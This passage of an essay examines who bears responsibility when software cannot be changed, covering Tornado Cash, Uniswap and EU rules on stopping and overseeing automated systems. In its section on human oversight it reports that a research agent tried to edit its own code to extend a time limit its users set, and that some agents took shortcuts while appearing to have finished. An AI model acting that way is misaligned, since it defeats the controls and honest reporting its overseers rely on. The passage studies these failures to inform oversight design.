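Whoever supplies a program's information has another kind of power. A blockchain program can't observe a river, so it relies on an *oracle*, a person or data service that reports facts to it. Grimmelmann points out that an oracle makes the final decision about how a contract applies to the world. If the county runs the gauge at the bridge, it could send the program a reading of 4.1 metres on the day a dam fails. The flooded families would get their money, but so would any household that stayed dry and made a claim, because the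 rule depends only on the reading.

The founders destroyed the key to leave the mayor nobody to bribe, but he can still try the engineer who looks after the gauge.

### When going around a system amounts to revising it

A way around a program can help people without giving anyone power over the program. The useful test is whether the old rule still settles the question that its designers gave it to settle. Several of the cases come out differently:

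| Way around | What happens to the old program | Does its rule still settle who gets the money? |
|---|---|---|
| The 2016 fork | It stays at its address without any ether | No, except on Ethereum Classic |
| The token company freezes the fund's money and reissues it elsewhere | It goes on deciding claims but can't pay them | No |
| The county chooses what reading to send | It runs as before | Only in form, because the county decides when it pays |
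| Liquity's corrected version | It goes on serving anyone who stays | Only for those who stay |
| A second relief fund with new money | It goes on paying by the bridge gauge | Yes, for the original ten million dollars |

Compensation falls at the bottom of this scale. In November 2025, for example, *Ethereum Fund Recovery Protocol (EFRP)* proposed giving the owners of locked ether a token they could gradually exchange for other ether. The Parity wallets would stay frozen, so the plan would revise nothing, even if every owner were eventually repaid in full.

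It is harder to say whether a tax would count as revising the fund. If the county taxed back every $2,000 that the program paid to a dry household and gave it to a flooded one, it would correct wrongful payments as thoroughly as a new rule would. It could do nothing about wrongful refusals, though, so it would have revised the fund for only one kind of mistake.

The test covers ability but not authority. An engineer who sends a false reading changes what the fund does, and so does a company that freezes its tokens on a whim, but neither has a right to. Their ability still matters to the families. If a court or the charity has the authority to ask the company for help, the company can't refuse by saying that nobody can change the program, and would have to explain why it is unwilling to.

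## Whether giving up control ends responsibility: the Tornado Cash cases

The developers of Tornado Cash have told courts in two countries that nobody, including them, can change the program. Thieves use it to hide where stolen cryptocurrency came from, and the developers say they had no way to stop this. A US appeals court, a Dutch criminal court and a New York jury have each dealt with part of that argument. In a related dispute, investors sued the developers of Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, over worthless tokens that strangers had sold there.

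### What Tornado Cash does and what its developers gave up

Payments on Ethereum are public, so anyone who learns that an address is yours can see what it receives and spends. Tornado Cash hides where money came from by pooling it with other people's. Willett (2024) explains the method in the appeals court's opinion, *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. A user sends a fixed amount, such as 100 ether, to a program called a pool and keeps a secret password. Later she can withdraw 100 ether to a new address by proving that she holds a valid password. The proof doesn't reveal which deposit the password belongs to.

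This works only if enough people take part. If five people have each deposited 100 ether, an onlooker who sees a withdrawal has a one in five chance of guessing whose it is. With a thousand depositors, the chance is one in a thousand. Honest users and thieves therefore help to hide each other.

Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev, Roman Semenov and other contributors put the first Tornado Cash programs on Ethereum in 2019. At first they could change the pools, because the code let an operator replace the component that checked withdrawal proofs. A dishonest operator could have installed one that accepted false proofs and then emptied the pools. In 2020 more than 1,100 people took part in a public ceremony to generate the program's cryptographic settings, and the developers then gave up the operator's power. At least twenty programs, including the pools, became immutable.

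Other parts could still change. The developers had a website that let people use the pools without writing any code. Holders of a token called TORN could vote on new projects and some optional features. A registry listed *relayers*, third parties who pay the network's fee for a withdrawal so the user doesn't have to send traceable ether to her new address first. On most withdrawals through a relayer, the registry charged the relayer a fee and passed it to TORN holders who had locked up their tokens to vote.

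None of this gave anyone power over the pools, as an attack in May 2023 showed. The attacker got TORN holders to approve a proposal containing hidden code, which gave the attacker more votes than everyone else combined. With those votes, the attacker could take the tokens that voters had locked up, but not the ether in the pools.

The courts faced different questions about this arrangement:

| Case | Question | Result |
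|---|---|---|
| Users against the US Treasury | Could the government sanction the immutable programs as someone's property? | No (November 2024) |
| Pertsev, in the Netherlands | Was he guilty of money laundering? | Yes, with a sentence of 64 months (May 2024) |
| Storm, in New York | Did he conspire to run an illegal money-transmitting business, launder money and evade sanctions? | Guilty on the first charge, no verdict on the others (August 2025) |
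| Investors against Uniswap's developers | Did the developers owe compensation for other people's frauds? | No (March 2026) |

### Whether anyone owned the pools

On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury's sanctions office blacklisted Tornado Cash, including its website and 37 of its programs, which made it illegal for Americans to use them. The office alleged that people had laundered more than $7 billion through Tornado Cash, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organisation. Six users sued. One of them, Tyler Almeida, had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine's war effort because he feared that Russian hackers would otherwise trace the gift to him. Another, Kevin Vitale, had started using it after someone linked his cryptocurrency to his physical address.

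The sanctions relied on a statute that lets the president block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The trial judge sided with the government. According to *Fifth Circuit rules OFAC cannot sanction Tornado Cash*, a commentary by the law firm BCLP, the judge held that the immutable programs were property and that the organisation of TORN holders had an interest in them because the programs brought it revenue.

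Willett and two other judges reversed that decision. Levin, McDonald and colleagues explain in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions* that the court held that property must be something a person can own and exclude other people from. Nobody can exclude anyone from the pools, and even under the sanctions the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money. The court also rejected two other ways of fitting the pools into the Treasury's rules. It held that they were not contracts, because a contract needs at least two parties and a depositor deals only with code, and that they were not services, because a service requires human effort.

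The judges answered the revenue argument by saying that Tornado Cash did not profit from the immutable programs. This answer is narrow, since the relayer registry would have had nothing to charge for without them. But the revenue argument was weak anyway, because a business can profit from something it doesn't own, as a café beside a public beach does.

Owning something is different from being able to change it. A museum may own a sculpture that the law forbids it to alter. Ethereum's users could freeze the pools with a fork, though none of them owns the pools. Willett called the code "uncontrollable", which was true for the developers and the TORN holders, the only people the court needed to consider.

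The ruling left the government free to act against people. The Treasury had sanctioned Semenov personally in 2023, and it kept him on the list when it removed Tornado Cash in March 2025. Levin and colleagues point out that the court also did not decide whether Tornado Cash as a whole was an "entity" that the government could sanction, or whether the Treasury can still sanction programs that someone is able to change.

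### Pertsev and the barrier he did not build

Dutch police arrested Pertsev in August 2022, and in May 2024 the district court of Oost-Brabant sentenced him to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. According to the Dutch judiciary's press release, *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars*, the court found that at least $1.2 billion from 36 thefts had gone through Tornado Cash, or $2.2 billion on a less restrictive count. The largest was the 2022 theft of $625 million from the online game Axie Infinity, of which the thieves put almost $450 million into Tornado Cash.

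Pertsev told the court that he had wanted to give people privacy, that users were responsible for any abuse, and that he could not prevent abuse because of how the program worked. The judges replied that the program worked as he and his co-founders had designed it, and that if he had wanted to be able to act against abuse, "then he should have built it in". They took control to mean control over the design. Kuflik had argued much the same about systems whose makers leave no way for humans to intervene.

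The judges also relied on what Pertsev knew. They called it common knowledge that criminals use mixers, and he had discussed particular thefts in chat groups while he kept improving the program. When victims and investigators contacted him, he told them he could do nothing. Under Dutch law, a person can act intentionally by knowingly accepting a considerable chance of a result. Pertsev therefore needed to foresee only that thieves would keep using the mixer, not the Axie Infinity theft in particular. Tracing is usually difficult because the person may not have been able to foresee the harm, but that difficulty hardly arises here, because the harm was already happening while he worked.

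The court's reasoning is less convincing where it says that Tornado Cash was more than a tool because the program itself did the concealing. A safe also conceals stolen jewellery, but few people would call its maker a launderer for that reason alone. His position would change if he knew that burglars regularly used his safes and he still kept making them harder to open. Pertsev's knowledge and continued work therefore justify the verdict better than the claim that the program acted.

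Keeping the power to change the pools might not have done much good either. The developers could have used it to refuse deposits from addresses on a list of known thieves. But a thief can send stolen ether to a new address and deposit it from there within minutes, while the US Treasury took about three weeks to list the Axie Infinity thieves' address. Once the ether is in a pool, nobody can tell which withdrawal belongs to the thief, so the only sure way to stop him is to block all withdrawals. To stop only the thief, the developers would have needed a different design from the start.

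Privacy Pools, a later mixer, lets a user prove that her withdrawal comes from an approved group of deposits without revealing which one is hers. This supports the court's view that Pertsev could have built some protection against criminal use into Tornado Cash, though its developers could not have copied a system that appeared years later. The judges' argument also assumes that he had a duty to build in such protection. Central banks issue banknotes knowing that criminals will spend them and having no way to stop it. Anyone who thinks Pertsev had a duty that central banks lack has to explain the difference, perhaps by pointing to how quickly a mixer can handle hundreds of millions of dollars.

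Pertsev appealed. In February 2025 he left prison under electronic monitoring to prepare his case.

### What Storm could still have changed

In New York, the prosecution of Storm depended more on what the developers did after 2020. Prosecutors accused him of helping criminals launder more than $1 billion. In August 2025 a jury convicted him of conspiring to run an illegal money-transmitting business but could not agree on the money laundering and sanctions evasion charges. Before the trial, prosecutors had dropped the claim that he should have registered the business. The jury had to consider whether the business moved money that he knew came from crime.

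The two sides disagreed about how much power Storm still had. His lawyers stressed that he couldn't alter the pools, take anyone's ether or stop a withdrawal. Prosecutors pointed to the website, which he and the other founders ran and could have used to check customers. In April 2022 the founders made the website block addresses on the US sanctions list. But prosecutors alleged in the indictment that the founders had agreed in private messages that this would not work, since a thief could easily get around it.

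Both sides were right about part of the system. Storm had no power to revise the pools, and a skilled thief could use them without the website. But the pools hide a thief only if other people use them, and most honest users relied on the website. Suppose a thief makes 60 deposits in a pool and honest users make 940. Each withdrawal then has a 6% chance of being the thief's. If the founders had kept the website closed from the start and only 40 honest deposits had come in, the chance would be 60%. The founders could therefore have made the pool much less effective at hiding a thief without changing its code, although this would also have taken away the privacy of people like Almeida.

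That power was limited, because honest deposits from earlier years would still have given a thief some cover, and someone else could have opened another website. Use of Tornado Cash fell sharply after the sanctions in 2022 but didn't end. In November 2026 a hacker who had stolen $270 million began moving tens of millions through it (Barrington 2026, *A Hacker Who Stole $270 Million Is Moving It Into Tornado Cash*).

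Whether Storm could control Tornado Cash may have mattered less to his conviction than either side's arguments suggest. In September 2024 the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, refused to dismiss the charges and held that a business can transmit money without controlling it. The jury gave no reasons for its verdict, so it is unclear whether the jurors thought Storm could have stopped the thieves. Two weeks after the verdict, a senior Justice Department official, Matthew Galeotti, said that prosecutors would not bring new charges of this kind over truly decentralised software if the person accused lacked custody and control of users' assets. The department was thus treating control as more important than Failla thought it was under the statute.

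According to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026), Storm asked Failla in September 2025 to acquit him, and she heard arguments the following April. She had not ruled when she set a retrial for 26 April 2027 on the two unresolved charges, which together carry a maximum sentence of 40 years. The appeals court's ruling on whether the pools were property doesn't settle the sanctions charge, because that charge concerns dealings with the Lazarus Group.

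Storm's lawyers have also cited a recent Supreme Court decision that the internet provider Cox was not responsible for customers who used its service to pirate music, even though Cox could have disconnected them. If the same reasoning covers Storm, providing a general service that others misuse would not be enough to make him responsible, and he wouldn't need to prove that he could do nothing to stop the misuse. But Cox was a civil copyright case, and Storm's retrial will also depend on what he knew and what he agreed to do.

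Storm complains of a double standard. Chainalysis, a company that helped the government build its case, had earned fees as a Tornado Cash relayer in 2022. This shows that people other than the founders helped run the service and profited from it, and that prosecutors chose whom to charge, but it doesn't show that Storm had no power.

### Uniswap and the sellers nobody could find

Uniswap is a set of programs on Ethereum that lets people trade tokens without a broker. Anyone can create a token and offer it there, including swindlers. Investors who lost money on fraudulent tokens could not identify the sellers, so they sued Uniswap Labs, which developed the exchange, as well as the company's founder, Hayden Adams, and several of its backers. The case went to Failla, who was later assigned Storm's case too.

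In her first ruling, *Risley v. Universal Navigation Inc*, Failla had to decide whether federal securities law applied to the developers and financial backers of a decentralised exchange, a question no court had faced before. She dismissed the claims in August 2023, comparing the suit to blaming the developer of a self-driving car because someone else used the car to rob a bank. She wrote that the plaintiffs "are looking for a scapegoat" because the people they wanted to sue could not be identified (CryptoSlate, 2026). An appeals court agreed in February 2025 that it "defies logic" to hold the author of a smart contract liable under those laws for a stranger's misuse of it.

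The investors tried again under state law. They alleged that more than 98% of the tokens traded through Uniswap's website were scams, and accused the developers of aiding fraud, breaking consumer protection laws and enriching themselves unjustly. Failla dismissed these claims too, on 2 March 2026, and did not allow another attempt. The law firm Croke Fairchild's commentary *Platform ≠ Participant* (2026) explains that she did not consider running a neutral marketplace "substantial assistance" to the fraud, even if fraud was common there. Bloomberg Law's *Uniswap Labs Crypto Exchange Spared From 'Scam Token' Lawsuit* (2026) reports that she also dismissed the claims because the investors had not sufficiently connected the developers' actions to the investors' losses.

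Failla's decision depended on whether Uniswap's developers had taken part in the frauds, not on whether they were powerless. They couldn't stop trades in the underlying programs, but they could remove tokens from their own website, and in 2021 they removed dozens. Croke Fairchild compares her reasoning with *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court held that Twitter had not aided a terrorist attack merely because the attackers' organisation used its service. Twitter could delete accounts, as Cox could disconnect customers. In American civil cases like these, a company that keeps control may be about as safe from liability as one that gives it up, provided it doesn't join in the wrongdoing.

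Uniswap would have fared worse under the Dutch judges' reasoning. If 98% of its tokens were scams, its developers would almost certainly have foreseen fraud. Willett's opinion cites a finding that criminals sent nearly a quarter of the money that went into mixers in 2022. The two figures measure different things, since a thousand scam tokens may attract less money than one popular token. Foreseeability alone can't explain why Pertsev went to prison and Adams did not have to pay. The Dutch court thought Tornado Cash's design suited criminals, whereas Failla saw Uniswap as an ordinary market with many crooked sellers.

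### From the courts' questions to the moral one

None of these courts had to decide who was morally responsible. Someone may be to blame for releasing a program that nobody owns. A person can act wrongly without committing a crime, and a civil court may dismiss a complaint only because the law gives those plaintiffs no claim against those defendants.

Thieves who use the pools are responsible for stealing the money and for hiding it, even though the pools work without human intervention and no one can exclude them. So even Willett's opinion, which seems to give the most support to the view that no one is responsible, does not describe a responsibility gap like the one the relief fund created, where no one intended the refusals. The swindlers who cheated the Uniswap investors were also responsible, but nobody could find them. In both cases, the open question is whether the developers share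 the responsibility.

The Dutch judgment indirectly supports the view that responsibility lies with those who gave up the power. Pertsev's decisive choice was to launch a mixer that could not distinguish thieves from other users. Giving up the operator's power a year later made little difference to the thieves, who would have been nearly as hard to stop if the developers had kept it, but it did protect honest users from the developers. So one can agree with the Dutch court about the design and still think the developers were right to give up their power.

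Failla's rulings differ on whether people can be responsible without control. In Storm's case, she accepted that someone could be guilty of transmitting money he never controlled, but only if he knew it came from crime. In the Uniswap case, she ruled that being the only people the investors could find did not make the developers liable for the investors' losses. Defenders of assigned responsibility might accept both rulings if they think punishment requires knowledge. Supporters of strict liability would object to the second because it leaves buyers of scam tokens with losses that a company earning fees from trades might have covered.

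The users who sued the Treasury make the case that giving up control is sometimes right. Almeida, who feared Russian hackers, was safer with no operator for them to bribe or threaten. But the thefts had victims, and according to Willett's opinion, North Korea pays for weapons programmes with laundered money. Neither court weighed that safety against these harms. The Dutch judges treated the lack of any means of control as a fault in Tornado Cash, though it was the main reason honest users trusted the program.

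The developers' conduct is easier to judge in stages. When they designed the pools in 2019, they could have expected some criminals to use them, though not on the scale that followed. In 2020 they gave up the power to change the pools, which threatened their users and would have done little to stop thieves. By the spring of 2022 they knew that thieves had deposited hundreds of millions of dollars, and they were still running the website and improving the service. Their earlier choice excuses them for not rewriting the pools that spring, but not for continuing work they could have stopped at any time. If they were to blame, it was most clearly for this continued work, which had little to do with whether the pools could be changed.

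### A weakness that no one can repair

Immutability matters more for a newer danger to the depositors themselves. On 6 December 2026, the Ethereum Foundation warned that some widely used cryptography was weak and urged Tornado Cash users to withdraw their money. Abrams (2026) reported in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* that the foundation said this cryptography could be attacked with today's computers, but that the Ethereum blockchain and ordinary wallets were safe.

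The weakness lies in BN254, a mathematical curve the pools use to check withdrawal proofs. According to CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit* (2026), the four main pools held about 306,483 ether, worth some $444 million, and a single forged proof could drain them. The Ethereum Foundation researcher Justin Drake said such attacks were within reach of well-resourced adversaries, though nobody had reported one. Users of some other programs that rely on the curve can vote to switch to a stronger one, but nobody can make that change to Tornado Cash short of a fork.

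If the developers had kept the power to replace the component that checks proofs, they might have been able to install a safer one. But the same power would have let them steal the money at any time since 2020. Depositors avoided that risk by accepting the risk of a flaw that no one could fix, and those who understood the program knew this. They therefore have less to complain about than the families in the valley, who never agreed to any risk.

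It is hard to blame the developers for choosing BN254. Cryptographers had lowered their estimates of its strength in 2016, but in 2020 it was the only curve of its kind that programs on Ethereum could use cheaply, and an attack still seemed far from practical. The developers could, however, have foreseen the more general risk that some part of the cryptography would weaken one day, as has happened to many older systems. A developer who accepted this might still have given up the power to revise the system, but would have had a strong reason to warn people against leaving money in the pools for years.

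The researchers who gave the warning had no more power over the pools than anyone else. In the first three hours, users withdrew about 5,150 ether. At that rate the pools would be empty in just over a week, if every depositor heard the news and still had the password. Depositors who have lost their passwords can't withdraw, and they have no other way to protect their ether if someone learns to forge a proof.

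## Laws and designs that require someone to keep the power

The Dutch judges told Pertsev that he should have built in a way to act against abuse. By then thieves had laundered more than a billion dollars, and no judgment could alter the pools. A legislature can impose the same requirement earlier, by banning the launch of any system that no one will be able to correct. Two European Union laws come close to this, although one mainly requires a way to stop a program and the other a way to override it.

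### Article 36 of the Data Act

The EU's Data Act, a 2023 law on who may obtain and use data, sets requirements for some smart contracts. While governments were still negotiating the law, CoinDesk's *EU Smart Contract Regulations Included in Council's Data Act Draft* (2023) called one requirement a "kill switch" and reported fears that most smart contracts could never comply.

Article 36 of the EU Data Act (final text on EUR-Lex) requires a smart contract to have internal functions that can reset, stop or interrupt it, and a way to end its transactions. The program must also resist manipulation, restrict access, and match the agreement it carries out. If someone has to shut it down, it must be possible to archive its code and records. According to Osborne Clarke's *What are the implications of the EU Data Act*, the vendor assesses its own compliance.

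"Reset" is the only word here that might mean more than stopping. The article doesn't define it, but people usually reset a machine to return it to an earlier state, which would leave the rule as it was. The article doesn't require that anyone be able to install a better rule. It also doesn't specify who must have the power to stop the system, or for how long. A vendor who built a stop mechanism and then destroyed the only key would find it hard to argue that the mechanism still exists, but the text leaves this unclear.

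Article 36 covers only smart contracts that carry out an agreement to make data available, and only when a business supplies them or deploys them for others. Suppose a carmaker sells engine data to repair shops through a program that releases each day's readings to whoever has paid. If a fault makes the program send drivers' locations as well, stopping it prevents nearly all further harm. But stopping a system does little when the harm comes from what it fails to do. A stop would not have paid any of the flooded families, and the article wouldn't apply to the relief fund anyway, because the fund shares no data.

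The rule is still in force, but the European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, would remove it, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a negotiating draft from May, gives the reasons: there are no agreed technical standards, terms such as "robustness" have no clear definition, and a compulsory stop may be incompatible with public blockchains, whose records nobody can alter. EU governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and now have to negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The package was still a proposal in mid-November.

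The third reason is weaker than it sounds, because a program can check a switch before each payment even if the blockchain's past records are permanent. Many programs already have a role whose holder can pause them. A compulsory stop is, however, incompatible with the promise that nobody can interfere, which is why some people use these programs.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a broader rule for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those that help decide who gets public benefits, credit or a job. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively for as long as they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse any output and stop the system safely. When a system identifies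 people from biometric data, two people must usually confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

The relief fund's program is probably too simple to count as AI under the Act. But suppose a public authority in the EU ran a similar fund, using a model trained on satellite pictures to decide which houses had flooded. If the model missed three hundred houses under trees, an official with an override could pay those families one at a time. This is much better than only being able to stop the system. But the model would still miss the same houses after the next flood, and Article 14 doesn't require anyone to be able to retrain it.

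The European Commission's *Article 20* comes closer to requiring revision power. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the AI Act must immediately make it comply, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. Only making the system comply is clearly a revision, and the provider may take one of the other actions where appropriate. But a provider that had given up all four powers would break the law as soon as the system needed correcting, so it has a good reason to keep at least one.

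The EU has postponed these duties. Under amendments that the Council of the EU published in July 2026, they apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as benefits and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in certain products, such as lifts. A system already in use on the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. For example, a bank that starts using a credit-scoring system in November 2027 never has to provide the oversight if it leaves the system unchanged, but has to comply if it significantly changes the design in 2029.

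The exemption spares owners from rebuilding every old system at once, but it also gives them a reason to leave a bad one unchanged. A system that nobody can change would keep the exemption permanently. The Product Liability Directive may similarly favour a manufacturer that gives up control. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, however, must take steps to comply by 2 August 2030 even if nothing has changed. If an authority's system had no workable oversight and no one could add it, the authority would probably have to replace the system.

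The same amendments ban AI systems that make realistic sexual images of people without their consent. Their preamble suggests that providers who keep effective control, for instance by offering the system through a website, could follow up reports of misuse. Other providers must take only the corrective measures that are reasonable given how they released the system, so less is required of a developer who has published a model's weights and can't recall them. But the ban can also apply to the release itself, when the developer last has full control, if the misuse was foreseeable and the developer had not taken adequate precautions.

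### When an overseer has real power

A law can give someone an override that she cannot use in practice. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) examine this problem in AI agents, which turn a user's goal into a plan and carry it out with other software. They did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists test agents on ordinary research tasks. Some agents seemed to have completed a task, but closer review showed they had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data.

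Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight requires adequate knowledge of what the system can do, sufficient observation of what it is doing, meaningful control over it, and intervention in time to prevent harm. The agent's user often has a pause button but doesn't know enough to tell when to press it. The director of the relief fund knows exactly what the program will do but has no way to pause it.

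The control also has to be out of the system's reach. Passi and Singh describe a test of The AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI, in which users could limit how long an experiment ran. When experiments took too long, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A separate problem is that people stop watching a system that is nearly always right.

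Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Passi and Singh argue that these people also need enough time, and that builders and deployers should share the work. They warn that users otherwise become "moral crumple zones", people who are blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

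A person who supervises many agents can quickly run out of time to judge their requests. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) borrows the idea of a "span of control", the number of workers one manager can supervise well. Suppose an employee oversees 40 agents and each asks for approval 12 times an hour. She has 480 requests to judge every hour, which leaves seven and a half seconds for each. She has full authority to refuse any of them, but she will probably approve almost all of them.

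Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat delegation as handing over authority and responsibility as well as a task. How much authority to give depends on the stakes, how long the task lasts, how easily someone can check the result, and whether anyone can undo it. A financial trade calls for tighter limits than a draft email. They also worry about chains of agents that pass work from one to the next. If each agent does whatever its rules don't forbid, a small misunderstanding can spread far down the chain, so they want agents that question doubtful requests or ask a person.

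They argue that the amount of oversight should change with the circumstances. An employer usually watches a new employee closely and relaxes later if the work is good. The founders of the relief fund instead fixed the amount permanently in launch week, before the program had paid any claims.

### A delay before any change

If the founders had kept the key but added a timelock that delayed any change for 30 days after its announcement, the director could have announced a second gauge on the tributary after the dam failed. The families would have waited about a month for their money, which is a long time for people who need a dry place to sleep. But they would have been paid eventually, provided the new rule accepted readings from the day of the flood.

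Depositors can withdraw their money during a timelock, but the families in the valley have nothing to withdraw. If a thief stole the key and announced a change that would send him all ten million dollars, the families would have 30 days' notice but no way to stop the transfer. Somebody, perhaps a panel of residents, would need the power to cancel changes during the delay, and could then also cancel the addition of the second gauge.

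The EU accepts this risk in its own lawmaking. The AI Act lets the Commission change certain details of the law, but under the amended text a change takes effect only if neither the Parliament nor the Council of the EU objects within three months.

Delays do the most harm when the fault is a security flaw. Thieves can learn where the weakness is from the announcement of a repair, and they then have a month to use it. The founders could have reduced that danger by letting any one trustee freeze payments for a few days while still requiring a long delay for a new rule. A trustee with a grudge could then freeze the fund during a flood, so the founders would also have had to limit how often each trustee could do this.

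### A key split among several people

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method that would let any three of five trustees use the founders' key. Suppose the key is the number 7. The founders choose a curve that has a height of 7 at x = 0, such as

y = x² + 2x + 7

and give each trustee one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 15), (3, 22), (4, 31) or (5, 42). Only one curve of this type passes through any three of these points, so three trustees can work it out and read off the 7. Two trustees learn nothing useful, because curves of this type through their two points can have any height at x = 0. Real keys are enormous numbers, and the arithmetic is slightly different.

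With this method, whoever combines the pieces briefly holds the whole key. A multisig account avoids this weakness by having each trustee sign the change separately.

The number of pieces required is a choice between two dangers. Suppose that over ten years each trustee has a 10% chance of turning thief and, separately, a 10% chance of losing her piece, and that no trustee's fate affects another's:

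| Pieces needed, out of five | Chance that enough trustees turn thief | Chance that too few pieces survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

With the key shared in three pieces, the valley loses an average of about $86,000 to theft over the ten years. Destroying the key would leave nobody able to correct the program, and the valley would lose about seven times as much, $600,000, in wrongful refusals if the tributary flooded once.

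The figures depend heavily on the trustees being independent. If three of them work for the county, the mayor can put pressure on all three at once. A 6% chance per decade that he tries and succeeds would cost $600,000 on average, enough to cancel the advantage. The founders would need to choose people with different employers, preferably including some who live outside the valley. They would also need a way to replace trustees who die, because each death would otherwise leave another piece missing.

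### Authority that runs out

The founders could have given the program the job for a limited time instead of relying on someone to take it away. Suppose its authority to pay claims ends after five years unless the trustees renew it, and the money goes back to the charity if they don't. The charity's staff or a panel of residents would then decide the claims, so letting the authority lapse would revise the system, not merely stop it.

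If the dam fails two years into the term, the program has three years left. With one flood a decade, it would refuse, on average, another $180,000 of good claims in that time. Without an expiry date, it would refuse $3.6 million over sixty years, if the money lasted. The expiry date also deals with the slow, accidental losses of power that delay and splitting handle badly. If every trustee dies or loses her piece, nobody can renew the program, so it ends by itself.

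It matters whose authority expires. If the founders had made the *trustees'* authority lapse unless the trustees renewed it, one missed meeting would have left the program running with nobody able to change it.

The Commission's power to change details of the AI Act lasts five years and extends automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects, though either can revoke it at any time. A similar rule would suit the relief fund badly, because the program would continue when nobody was paying attention. If the program instead ended by default, a careless charity might let it expire just before a flood. Anyone who would control the returned money would also have a motive to let it expire. The founders could have reduced both problems by setting renewal for the dry season and sending the money to a different charity.

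A renewal can also serve as a test. A key that nobody has used for ten years may be lost or may no longer work. If three trustees have to sign every year, people in the valley will find out if anything is missing while there is still time to replace it.

### Code and keys in escrow

In a source-code escrow, a software supplier deposits its code with an independent party, who releases it to the customer if a specified event occurs, usually the supplier's bankruptcy. This helps with practical cases, such as the version of the relief fund whose contractor has closed. A good deposit there would include the code, tests and build instructions, which might make a safe change affordable for the charity. The charity would still have to hire a programmer who could read the code.

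How useful an escrow is depends on the conditions for releasing the code. Houston's teachers needed someone to check their scores while SAS was in business and protecting its trade secrets, so an escrow that released the code only on bankruptcy would not have helped them. The deposited code may also be out of date. If the supplier changes the running program 50 times and updates the deposit once, the customer receives code for an older version of the system.

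Putting the code in escrow would not help the strict version of the fund, because the code is already public and no one has the key. The founders could have put the key in escrow, for example with a bank that would release it only on a court's order. A flooded family could then have gone to court, and a judge's order to add a second gauge would have led to some money being paid out. This would have been slow and expensive. Thieves could also have stolen the key from the bank, and governments could have ordered the bank to use it, however strictly its contract forbade it to act without a court order.

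### When the keyholder is the danger

All four designs leave somebody with power, and the founders destroyed the key because they did not trust anybody to have it. The malicious upgrades that Wang and colleagues counted show that the founders' worry is reasonable. A legal duty to keep the power could make things worse, because every thief and every government would know that there is someone worth coercing. It would also remove the credible commitment that makes some of these systems valuable.

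One reply is to limit what the power can do. The founders could have written the program so that trustees may add gauges and change the required water level, but may send money only to households on the valley's property register, and never more than $2,000 for each flood. Someone who stole the key could then pay the wrong households but could not pay himself, unless he owned a house there. The limit has to be harder to change than the gauges, or the thief would remove it first. But if nobody can change the limit, the founders have made part of the system impossible to revise, even though $2,000 may not buy a new boiler in thirty years.

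Some fixed limits are much safer than others, however. The founders had good reason to fix the ban on trustees paying themselves, since a flood is unlikely to make it seem mistaken. They had no comparable reason to fix a rule about one gauge at one bridge, which depends on facts that can change overnight.

Coercion is harder to deal with than theft, because it may come from people with legal authority. If all the trustees live in the valley, a local judge can order them to help the flooded families, and a corrupt mayor can threaten them. If they live in five different countries, both the judge and the mayor will have trouble reaching them. No arrangement of keys can block unjust orders while allowing just ones. A public delay helps a little, since a threatened trustee can sign and still hope that someone cancels the change, but this only moves the pressure to whoever can cancel it.

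The objection succeeds for some systems. The week-long raffle needs no keyholder, and Tornado Cash's honest users had reason to fear one. A sensible duty would therefore depend on much the same things that Tomašev and colleagues use to classify tasks, especially how long the system will run and how bad its mistakes can be. It should also depend on whether the people affected agreed to the system and can leave it. All of these factors favor keeping the power to revise the relief fund, because the program may run for decades, the losses to families in the valley are serious, and those families did not agree to the program and cannot leave it.

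Such a legal duty would also be fairly easy to enforce against the fund's founders, who needed a registered charity and ten million dollars. A regulator could refuse to let the charity transfer the money until it had named its trustees and shown that they could change the rule. Someone who publishes a program under a false name and waits for strangers to put money into it needs no one's permission, and regulators would have to find that person before they could enforce the duty.
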